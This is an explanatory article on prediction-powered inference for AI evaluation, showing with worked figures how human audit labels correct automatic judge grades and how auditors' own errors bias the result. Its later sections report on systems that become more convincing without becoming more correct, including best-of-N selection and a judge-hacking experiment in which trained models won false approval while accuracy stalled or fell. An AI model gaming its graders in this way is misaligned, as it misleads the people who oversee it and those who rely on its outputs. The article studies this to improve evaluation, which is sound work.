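# Human audit labels in prediction-powered inference when evaluated systems can mislead the auditors

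## How a small human audit corrects a large set of automatic grades

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for estimating an average from a few expensive, accurate measurements and many cheap, rough ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a tool for science, with examples from astronomy, genomics, ecology and other fields. People who evaluate artificial intelligence have since adopted it because careful human grading of a model's answers is slow and expensive, while a second language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply. PPI uses a small set of human verdicts to correct the large set of automatic grades. It also gives a confidence interval, a range that should contain the right value in, say, 95% of repetitions.

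That guarantee is about the grades humans would give the outputs. It applies to whether the outputs are actually correct only where those grades are right, and some wrong outputs convince human graders as easily as they pass automatic checks. Understanding how such errors affect the guarantee requires some of the arithmetic behind it.

An evaluated system produces outputs, such as answers to medical questions or changes to a computer program. An automatic judge, usually another language model, marks every output pass or fail. Human auditors then mark a small random sample of the outputs, and each of their verdicts is an audit label. The calculation estimates the approval rate, the share of outputs that the auditors would pass if they read them all. The truth about an output is whether it actually has the property in question, regardless of how the judge or the auditors marked it.

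### The estimate and its interval

Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs and the automatic judge passes 80% of them. Auditors read a random sample of 400 and pass 69%. The two sets of verdicts on those 400 outputs compare as follows.

| | Auditors pass | Auditors fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 264 (66%) | 56 (14%) | 320 (80%) |
| Judge fails | 12 (3%) | 68 (17%) | 80 (20%) |
| Total | 276 (69%) | 124 (31%) | 400 |

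Write J for the judge's pass rate over all N outputs, j for its pass rate on the n audited ones, and h for the auditors' pass rate on those same n. The PPI estimate is

J + (h − j)

The term in brackets is the rectifier, the average difference between audit labels and automatic grades. Here it is 69 − 80 = −11 points, which equals the 3% of outputs that the judge wrongly failed minus the 14% that it wrongly passed. The estimate is therefore 80 − 11 = 69%.

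This estimate equals the auditors' own figure only because the judge passes 80% of both the audited outputs and the full set. In a random sample, the two rates usually differ slightly. If the judge had passed 78% of the audited outputs, the sample would look a little harder than the full set, and the estimate would rise to 80 + (69 − 78) = 71%.

The estimate is unbiased for the approval rate, however inaccurate the judge is. Over many repetitions of the random draw, J and j both average out to the rate at which the judge passes outputs of this kind. They cancel, leaving the average of h, which is the approval rate. If the judge passed everything, for example, J and j would both be 100% and the estimate would equal h, the audit's own approval rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

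The judge's quality matters for precision. Let y be the audit label of a single output and f its automatic grade, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √( var(y − f)/n + var(f)/N )

In the example, the judge and the auditors disagree on 17% of outputs, so var(y − f) is 0.17 − 0.11² ≈ 0.158, and var(f) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The estimated approval rate is 69%, give or take 4.0 points. The audit alone, with var(y) = 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 0.214, would give a margin of 4.5 points. Almost all the uncertainty in the combined estimate comes from the 400 audited outputs, so even unlimited automatic grades would reduce the margin only to 3.9 points.

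### Weighting the judge

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. Replace the judge with a coin toss and the margin grows to 6.7 points, much worse than ignoring the automatic grades altogether. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, removed most of this risk by giving the automatic grades an adjustable weight λ. For an average, their estimate is

h + λ(J − j)

Setting λ to 0 leaves the audit alone, and setting it to 1 gives back the original PPI estimate. Any fixed value in between is also unbiased, since J − j averages out to zero. The value with the smallest variance is

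λ = cov(y, f) / ( (1 + n/N) × var(f) )

The covariance in the example is 0.66 − 0.69 × 0.80 = 0.108, which makes λ about 0.65. The estimate stays at 69%, because J and j are equal, and the margin falls to 3.7 points. Getting the same margin without the judge would take about 595 audit labels instead of 400.

These margins apply when the 400 outputs are drawn separately from the same source as the 10,000, and both sets are samples of the system's general behavior. If an evaluator instead draws the 400 from within the 10,000 and is interested only in those 10,000, a formula from *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) gives slightly smaller margins of 3.8 points for PPI, 4.4 for the audit alone and 3.6 with λ tuned.

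### Why the human labels cannot be thinned away

Automatic grades can only partly make up for an audit of just a few dozen outputs. How much they help depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the audit labels. Even with unlimited automatic grades, tuned PPI multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for pass/fail grades, no other unbiased estimator does better if it uses only the grades and does not model how they depend on the prompt. In the example, ρ is about 0.58, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1.52, and the developer's 10,000 outputs already give 1.49.

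Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system passes. In that case ρ² is at most one half, and even the best possible method can at most halve the number of labels needed. For a yes/no classification task, the condition means the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades. This is usually the case with the newest models, for which no clearly better judge exists.

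A short calculation shows where the half comes from. Disagreements consist of false alarms, which the judge fails and the auditors pass, and of missed failures. The system's failures consist of caught failures and missed ones. If disagreements are at least as common as failures, then false alarms must be at least as common as catches, so at most half of the outputs that the judge fails deserve it. Call that share a, and let c be the share of the system's failures that the judge catches. With u for the share of outputs that the auditors fail and v for the share that the judge fails,

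ρ² = (a − u)/(1 − u) × (c − v)/(1 − v)

The first factor is at most one half when a is at most one half, and the second is at most 1 when the judge's grades correlate positively with the labels.

The theorem does not apply to the judge in the running example, because the judge agrees with the auditors on 83% of outputs and the auditors pass only 69%. The auditors also fail 85% of the outputs the judge fails. But the judge catches only 68 of the 124 failures in the sample, and this leniency limits the saving to a factor of about 1.5. In general, agreement is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. If the auditors pass 90% of a system's outputs and a judge passes 90% at random, the judge agrees with the auditors 82% of the time and its overall pass rate is exactly right, but its grades cannot reduce the size of the audit.

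Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons graded by experts. With pass/fail grades, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two in every pairing of judge and system except when a leading model of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a pass/fail verdict helped, but the factor still stayed below two for systems about as good as the judge. Larger savings are possible when a task is much easier to grade than to perform. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the system's mistakes, the maximum saving rises to a factor of 2/ε, so a judge with half the system's error rate could at best cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. The limit also applies to cheap human graders, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers,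 when they stand in for experts.

A very small audit creates a further problem because λ must also be estimated from the audit labels. With few labels, the error in estimating λ can outweigh the precision gained from the judge's grades. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this holds only in the limit of many labels. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the audit alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.05 for 400 labels, far below the example's 0.58, but 0.24 for 20 labels. For pass/fail grades, the formula is only a rule of thumb.

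Reusing the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate also introduces a small bias, and makes the standard interval narrower than the interval from the labels alone even when the estimate is less precise. On a set of protein-structure predictions with a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the right value only 87% of the time at 20 labels, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Their remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the audit in two, chooses λ on one half and computes the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This removes the bias, but if the judge's grades carry no information, it inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of half a percent for 400 labels and 11% for 20. These problems are negligible for an audit as large as the one in the example, but they matter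 for the small audits that would save evaluators the most labelling.

### Use in AI evaluation

PPI has spread despite this, because saving a third of the labelling is worthwhile when experts do it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI to machine translation, estimating the difference between two systems' human scores. It shows that the share of human annotation an automatic metric saves is roughly the squared correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones. It proposes ranking metrics by this number, so a metric with a value of 0.4 saves about 40% of the annotators' work. The same rule gives a saving of about a third in the running example.

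*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where people grade individual documents but the metric covers a whole page of results, and tests it on a live product. Emmenegger and colleagues audit language models on questions about the 2024 US presidential election to test whether the substance of a model's answers changes when it has information about the user's demographics or politics. Because each comparison has only a handful of labels, they also use data from related comparisons to improve their estimates.

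The technique also suits public leaderboards. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, note that in October 2026 the top model on the Arena site's mathematics leaderboard had plausible ranks from 1 to 29. Their method adds a judge's predictions to the human votes and lets the platform steer votes towards the most informative match-ups. They also prove that with an imperfect judge the platform must keep choosing a share of match-ups at random, because inference is no longer valid if that share falls to zero.

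### What has to hold for the interval to be valid

The evaluator must choose at random which outputs the auditors read. If the auditors skip long outputs, the rectifier measures the judge's errors only on short ones and corrects the rest by the wrong amount. Outputs can have different chances of selection, as long as the evaluator knows those chances. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) send more audits to outputs where the human verdict is hard to predict, while giving every output some minimum chance of selection. They then weight each label by the inverse of that chance, so an output with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. On data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, they needed about 870 human labels to reach a fixed precision, compared with about 1,100 for the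 best competing method. Such weighting doesn't help when the verdict itself affects whether a label is missing, for instance when auditors give up on outputs that they would have failed. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that every method they tried is then biased, including the plain average of the labels.

The audited outputs and the rest must also come from the same population, meaning the same system answering the same mix of prompts. An audit of last month's version gives no valid correction for this month's. The judge must be developed without using the audit labels. If engineers adjust its instructions until it matches the 400 audit labels, its errors on those 400 will be smaller than its errors elsewhere, and the rectifier will correct too little. Song and colleagues demonstrate this effect on housing prices, where reusing the training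 data for inference produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the right value too often.

Finally, the audit labels have to equal the quantity of interest. This condition is part of the definition of the label, and Song and colleagues do not list it among their core assumptions, which cover the common population, the separately trained judge and complete input data. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the small data set "gold-standard", describe it as "trusted but scarce", and state that they use "labeled" and "gold-standard" interchangeably. Their first example of a gold standard is an experimental laboratory technique. In AI evaluation, a person's verdict replaces the experiment, but the term is still used. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a paper on correcting automatic judges, uses the term "gold-standard human labels".

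Some of the 2026 work is more exact about what it measures. Emmenegger and colleagues call their labels ground truth "not because they are noiseless, but because they define the target measurement process", and they average many annotators' scores for each item to reduce noise. Gao, Hu and colleagues define their target as the population mean of human labels, and Sargent and colleagues define theirs by human preferences. These definitions suit a leaderboard of what users prefer, because preference is the quantity of interest. But human approval of a proof or a piece of code is different from its correctness or safety, so an interval of 69% give or take 4 points estimates only the approval rate.

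## What the guarantee says when audit labels can be wrong

Auditors can approve a wrong output, and they can reject a correct one. Let θ be the system's true accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct. Let f be the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that the auditors approve (from here on, f no longer stands for an automatic grade). Let m be the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that they reject. The auditors then approve

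approval rate = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

Subtracting θ gives the gap between the approval rate and the truth:

approval rate − θ = (1 − θ)f − θm

The first term is the share of all outputs that the auditors wrongly approve, and the second is the share that they wrongly reject. The size of the audit does not appear in the formula.

Suppose that 60% of the outputs in the running example are correct, and that the auditors approve 30% of the wrong outputs and reject 5% of the correct ones. The correct outputs they approve are 57% of all outputs and the wrong ones are 12%, which add up to the 69% approval rate that the audit found. That rate is 9 points higher than the true share of correct outputs, even though the auditors judge 85% of outputs correctly.

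The direction of the gap depends on the system's accuracy. With these error rates, the gap disappears at an accuracy of f/(f + m), about 86%, and above that point approval understates accuracy. A system that is right 95% of the time would get an approval rate of about 92%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derived the same relation for automatic judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their example judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so it overrates systems below 75% accuracy and underrates those above. In medicine, *Multinomial tree models for assessing the status of the reference* makes an equivalent distinction between the observed prevalence of a condition, which comes from an imperfect reference test, and the share of people who actually have it.

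Random auditor errors can also create a gap between the approval rate and true accuracy. An auditor who misjudges 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones would approve only 90.5% of the outputs of a system that is 95% accurate, because there are far more correct outputs than wrong ones to misjudge.

Asking several auditors about each output can reduce independent errors, but not errors that they all make. If each auditor has an independent 30% chance of approving any wrong output, a majority vote of three approves about 22% of them. But if 30% of the wrong outputs fool everyone and the rest fool no one, the majority still approves 30%. Some evidence suggests that errors cluster on particular items. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Errors varied much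 more between items than between annotators, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. They counted a label as an error when it departed from the annotators' consensus, so they could not detect a mistake that all four made.

### More labels, same error

The PPI interval for the running example is about 65% to 73%. Over repeated audits, intervals computed this way contain the approval rate 95% of the time, as guaranteed. They contain the true accuracy of 60% only when the estimate falls at least 5 points below its average, which happens in about 0.7% of repetitions. The following results show the effect of changing the number of audit labels while keeping everything else the same.

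| Audit labels | Typical interval | Contains the approval rate (69%) | Contains the truth (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61–77% | 95% of the time | 38% of the time |
| 400 | 65–73% | 95% of the time | 0.7% of the time |
| 1,600 | 67–71% | 95% of the time | almost never |

The small audit does better in the last column only because its interval is wide. Extra precision from the automatic judge makes the interval less likely to contain the truth, just as extra labels do. With 400 labels and no judge, the interval contains the truth 2.7% of the time. Plain PPI lowers that to 0.7%, and PPI with a tuned weight lowers it to 0.3%. If the auditors read all 10,000 outputs, there would be no sampling error, but the result would still be about 69%.

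Evaluators already know this failure from automatic judges. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, confidence intervals around a judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found 0% coverage for some comparisons on real Chatbot Arena votes. PPI corrects for the judge's errors by comparing its labels with the auditors' labels, but it doesn't check the auditors' labels against anything.

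The consequences are most serious when the estimated failure rate is used to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test treats human labels as the truth and caps the chance of certifying a system that exceeds the limit, for instance at 5%. Suppose the limit is 35% and the system is the one above, which fails 40% of the time but whose auditors see failures only 31% of the time. The paper's baseline, a standard test on the 400 audit labels alone, would certify this system about half the time.

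### Comparing two systems

Evaluators often care less about a system's exact accuracy than about whether it beats another one, and it is tempting to assume that the auditors' errors cancel in a comparison. They cancel only partly, even in the best case. If the auditors have the same f and m for both systems, then

difference in approval = (1 − m − f) × difference in accuracy

In the example, the multiplier is 0.65, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 6.5 points. The better system still scores higher, but detecting its lead with the same reliability takes about 2.1 times as many labels as with perfect auditors.

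Differential error, where the rates differ between the systems, is more damaging. If a second version of the system is still 60% accurate but its wrong outputs are more convincing, the auditors might approve 48% of them instead of 30%. Its approval rate would then be 76.2%, which is 7.2 points higher than the first version's, with no improvement in accuracy. Even if the second version's true accuracy fell to 58%, its approval rate would be 75.3%, still 6.3 points higher than the first version's.

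| System | True accuracy | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 60% | 30% | 5% | 69.0% |
| Equally accurate, more convincing | 60% | 48% | 5% | 76.2% |
| Less accurate, more convincing | 58% | 48% | 5% | 75.3% |

With 400 human-audited outputs from each system and no automatic judge, the less accurate system would show a statistically significant lead about half the time. With 1,600 each, it would do so about 98% of the time.

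High overall label accuracy gives limited protection against this. Egami and Shin (2026) warn in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that AI measurements can seriously bias later analyses even when they are more than 90% accurate, because their errors correlate with the variables under study. In an audit, the variable under study is which system produced the output. A difference in style is enough to create the correlation if one system's answers are longer or more confident and their mistakes are harder for auditors to spot. The false approval rate can also rise when developers train or select systems for approval.

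PPI protects a comparison against differential error from the automatic judge, provided that each system has its own audit. If the judge favours one system, the audit of that system measures the bias and the rectifier removes it. But if the human auditors favour the same system, the rectifier adds their bias to the estimate.

### What the audit still establishes

When audit labels can be wrong, the interval is still valid for how often auditors like these, with the same instructions and time per output, would approve the system's outputs. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines the true label in subjective tasks as the one that a specified adjudication procedure would assign. The paper says that extending the result to an objective property requires assuming that the procedure captures that property. PPI cannot test that assumption because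 its formula uses only automatic grades and human labels.

The rectifier also remains a valid measure of how far the judge's pass rate differs from the auditors', but a difference does not show that the judge is wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same confusion in medicine, where researchers who assume a perfect reference test blame every disagreement on the new test. In the example, an infallible automatic judge would pass exactly 60% of the outputs and the auditors would pass 69%, so the rectifier would be +9 points. PPI would then change an accurate estimate of 60% to 69%.

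Agreement between the judge and the auditors can be equally misleading. The judge in the running example passes 80% of outputs when only 60% are correct, so it must be wrong on at least 20% of outputs. It disagrees with the auditors on only 17%, so both must make the same mistake on some outputs. Their grades match on those outputs, which therefore contribute zero to the rectifier. As *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains, strongly correlated errors make a classifier look more accurate than it is when the reference standard is imperfect.

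Rankings survive under conditions that the evaluator has to argue for. If f and m are the same for both systems and add up to less than 100%, the more accurate system has the higher approval rate. If the false approval rates differ, the order depends on how much they differ. Suppose the less accurate system has accuracy θ₂ and trails by d points, its false approval rate is g points higher than the other system's rate f, and m is the same for both. It overtakes the better system when

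(1 − θ₂) × g > (1 − m − f) × d

For the system at 58%, trailing by 2 points, a false approval rate 3.1 points higher is enough. A system at 50%, trailing by 10 points, would need 13 points. Large differences in approval are therefore safer evidence of a real lead than small ones, but only if there is reason to think the auditors' error rates are similar for both systems. The same condition applies when comparing successive releases of a product, because a steady rise in approval could come from better answers or from a steady rise in f.

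### When approval is the target

One objection is that misleading the auditors doesn't make their labels wrong, because the evaluation was meant to measure human approval. Song and colleagues list average human evaluation scores and differences between competing models among the usual targets of PPI in language-model evaluation. If the target is the average human score, the auditors' scores are correct labels by definition.

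The objection is right about properties that the verdict itself makes true. If a user prefers one answer to another, no later discovery about the answers can show that the user did not prefer it at the time. The same goes for whether readers find an explanation clear. For these properties, f and m are zero by definition, and the interval covers the intended quantity as long as the auditors are a fair sample of the users or readers.

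Other properties do not depend on the verdict, which is only evidence of them. A reviewer's approval does not make a program run, and a mathematician's approval does not make a proof sound. A jury's guilty verdict makes a defendant legally guilty, but it is only evidence that the defendant committed the crime.

A review of dental AI, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, shows that the same labels can be adequate for one claim and inadequate for another. Experts mark dark areas on X-rays of tooth roots, and a model learns to find them. The expert marks are an adequate standard if developers claim that the model detects a visible feature of the X-ray, but not if they claim that it detects disease, because the disease is in the tissue, not the image. Even a three-dimensional scan, which is independent of the original X-ray, finds only about 90%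 of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

Many of the ratings evaluators collect fall between these poles. Song and colleagues mention factuality, helpfulness and toxicity. A factuality rating only indicates whether a statement is true. Where helpfulness falls depends on whether it means that users felt helped or that the advice worked. For offensiveness, Chew and colleagues allow each annotator their own correct answer, so two people with different thresholds can disagree without either being wrong. But annotators can still make mistakes by their own standards. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive may regularly miss it and so approve remarks they would condemn if they noticed the tone.

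A hasty preference is a harder case. Suppose a user picks a confident answer over a hesitant one, then changes their mind on learning that the confident answer got its main fact wrong. The first choice was a real preference, and it is the right thing to measure if the evaluator wants to predict which chatbot people will pick at first sight. But the user chose that answer partly because it seemed true, so the preference was also partly an indicator of truth. The evaluator can check whether the auditor would withdraw the verdict on learning more about the output. If so, θ can stand for the share of outputs that the auditor would approve after learning more, f for the share of the others that get a hasty approval, and the same formula for the gap applies.

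Such reversals occur even when nobody is trying to mislead. In the study by Chew and colleagues, the four annotators reviewed their pooled labels and explanations two months after the labelling, without knowing whose they were. By the model's estimate, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own earlier labels, though with only four annotators the plausible range is 2% to 21%. The task was to judge how two sentences relate, so the figure is weak evidence about preferences between chatbots. Still, it shows that a person's considered verdict can differ from their first one often enough to matter.

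Reflection does not fully settle the question, because it has no natural stopping point and further argument can mislead people as well as inform them. An evaluator who wants reflective verdicts has to decide how much time the auditors get, what they may look up and who may advise them. Chew and Williams' approach fits here because any such procedure defines a target that labels can match. This is reasonable for matters of taste. For code or proofs, defining correctness as whatever the reviewers approve would make the interval valid, but people who run the code need it to work.

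### Correcting for known error rates

If f and m are known, the approval rate can be turned back into an accuracy by rearranging the first formula:

θ = (approval rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, (69 − 30)/65 gives 60%, the true figure. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose approval is unrelated to the truth.

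Recent work on language models applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the automatic judge, with audit labels as the truth. Let s be the share of human-approved outputs that the judge passes, and t the share of human-rejected outputs that it passes. With J again for the judge's overall pass rate, the estimate is

(J − t) / (s − t)

In the running example, s is 264/276, or 95.7%, and t is 56/124, or 45.2%. The estimate is (80 − 45.2)/(95.7 − 45.2), or 69%, the same as with PPI. PPI adds the rectifier to the judge's pass rate, whereas Rogan–Gladen models how the judge responds to good and bad outputs and works backwards from that.

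Working backwards makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies every sampling error. In the example, the Rogan–Gladen margin is 6.5 points, compared with 4.0 for PPI and 4.5 for the audit labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, with many labels, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen. It also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with human labels for 10% of the votes. Tuned PPI gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they almost always contained the right answer but ruled out very little.

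*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to ranges learned from the labelled sample, to try to make error-rate models more stable. This allows some bias but reduces variance, and it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% relative to the other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that let the rates vary with the judge's confidence cut the error by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative.

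Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. It stays unbiased even when the share of good outputs differs between the audited sample and the full set, as long as s and t are the same in both. Suppose the developer reuses last month's audit, and the judge passes 85% of the outputs from this month's version. PPI subtracts the old 11 points and gives 74%. Rogan–Gladen gives 79%, which is right if s and t have not changed, because this judge's pass rate rises by only about half a point for each extra point of human approval.

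Both methods estimate the approval rate. Lee and colleagues define true accuracy by human judgment and state in a footnote that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. Shen and colleagues take their reliable labels from an "expensive oracle", such as a human expert. Modelling the judge better does not change the 9-point gap in the example.

An evaluator could instead apply the correction to the auditors, using values of f and m from outputs whose correctness is known. But these rates depend on the system that produced the outputs as well as on the auditors. Suppose an evaluator measures f = 30% and m = 5% on the first version in the comparison above and uses the same rates for the less accurate, more convincing version. The correction gives the right accuracy for the first version, 60%. It lowers the other version's score from 75.3% to 69.6%, still far above its true accuracy of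 58%, and that version's false lead grows from 6.3 points to 9.6. Correcting two systems with the same rates divides the difference between their scores by Youden's index, so when the index is positive, the correction can widen a false lead but can't reverse it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data from automatic judges. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (Youden's index 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). The uncorrected grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for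 each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned PPI, with labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points. A second judge produced the same pattern.

An evaluator can measure the causes of some differences in error rates. If a judge is more lenient with long answers, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating its error rates separately for each range of lengths, correcting within each range and then averaging. This doesn't help with causes nobody has recorded. Fiedler recommends checking Youden's index on every system before using the same error rates for all of them, but warns that passing the check is not enough. On mathematics questions, there was no detectable difference in the index between the two models, and Gemma's true accuracy was only 0.3 points higher. Correcting both models with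 shared error rates nevertheless put Gemma behind by 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero.

An evaluator needs a random sample of each system's outputs whose correctness is already known to run the same check on human auditors. With that sample, the evaluator can use it as the audit and treat the auditors' verdicts as another set of grades to correct.

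## When grader error becomes exploitable

So far, the false approval rate f has been fixed for each system, but it depends on the outputs as well as the grader, so it can rise even if the grader doesn't change. An exploitable evaluator is a grader whose errors become more frequent when developers train or select systems for its approval. Automatic judges and human auditors can both be exploitable.

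Grader error is fixed in advance if nobody has used the grader's verdicts to shape or choose the system. Auditors who miss a third of arithmetic slips this month will probably miss a third next month, so an evaluator can measure the miss rate f once, on outputs with known answers, and reuse the figure for similar outputs. If a developer uses the verdicts to choose among candidate systems, each candidate's f stays the same, but the developer tends to pick one with a high f, so a figure measured on typical candidates is too low for the chosen system. Training on the verdicts changes the outputs themselves and can produce kinds of mistake that no earlier sample contained, in which case old measurements of f may be worthless.

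Zhou (2026) points out in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong outputs. This limits the damage to 40 points in the running example, and to 5 points for a system that is right 95% of the time.

### Choosing the most approved version

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often release the one that scores best. Suppose ten checkpoints are all 60% accurate and the auditors reject 5% of the correct outputs from each, but the false approval rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Only 40% of the outputs are wrong, so the approval rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. If the rates are normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the most approved checkpoint has an expected approval rate of about 72%,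 an apparent gain of 3 points over the average of 69%. Its accuracy is still 60%, and its false approval rate is about 38%.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows each approval rate exactly. With 400 audit labels per checkpoint and no automatic judge, sampling error adds a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the winner's measured lead over the average grows to about 4.7 points. A fresh audit of the winner would remove the 2.7 points from lucky sampling. The other 2 points would remain because the auditors' true approval rate for that checkpoint is higher than average.

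Searching over more checkpoints makes the problem worse, though slowly. With exact approval rates, the expected gain is 4 points for 27 checkpoints and 5 points for 100. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena votes record preferences, so a high score there is not an error in itself, but a developer could run the same kind of search on human ratings of correctness.

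Selecting on approval still helps when the candidates differ in accuracy. If accuracy also varied, independently of f and with a standard deviation of 3 points, the most approved of the ten checkpoints would be about 3.2 points more accurate than average. A developer who could select on true accuracy would gain 4.6 points. Approval is most misleading when the candidates are nearly equal in accuracy, as successive checkpoints often are.

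A developer can also select among individual outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a system writes N answers to the same prompt and returns the one that a judge scores highest. If all of the system's answers to a hard question are wrong, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 83%. Zhou found that best-of-N selection produced convincing wrong answers in code and competition mathematics without any training. Automated searches for better prompts can have a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports cases in production systems where such searches imitated the judge's phrasing.

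### Training against an automatic judge

Training a system for a judge's approval can lead to judge hacking, in which the system wins approval through the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured the extent of this in an October 2026 experiment with two small language models, the 0.5-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Wang first fine-tuned them on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, after which they solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems, respectively.

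Wang then trained the model with reinforcement learning for 150 to 250 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and training raised the probability of answers that the judge scored highly. The judge received the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and had to classify the final answer as right or wrong immediately. Wang tested twelve pairings of model and judge, with two to four runs each. For each pairing, he set the passing score so that the judge initially approved 80% of correct answers, then kept that score fixed.

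The table lists the pairings from the best judge to the worst. Judge quality is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Trained model | Judge quality at start | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
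| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% |
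| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% |

False approval rose in every pairing, but average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any pairing at any stage, and it fell sharply under the weakest judges. With the 3B Qwen judge, the smaller model's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

As a control, Wang repeated the training with rewards for correct answers. The larger model gained 5.4 points of accuracy (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it had failed to improve under them. The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero, and its training may have been too short to teach it much.

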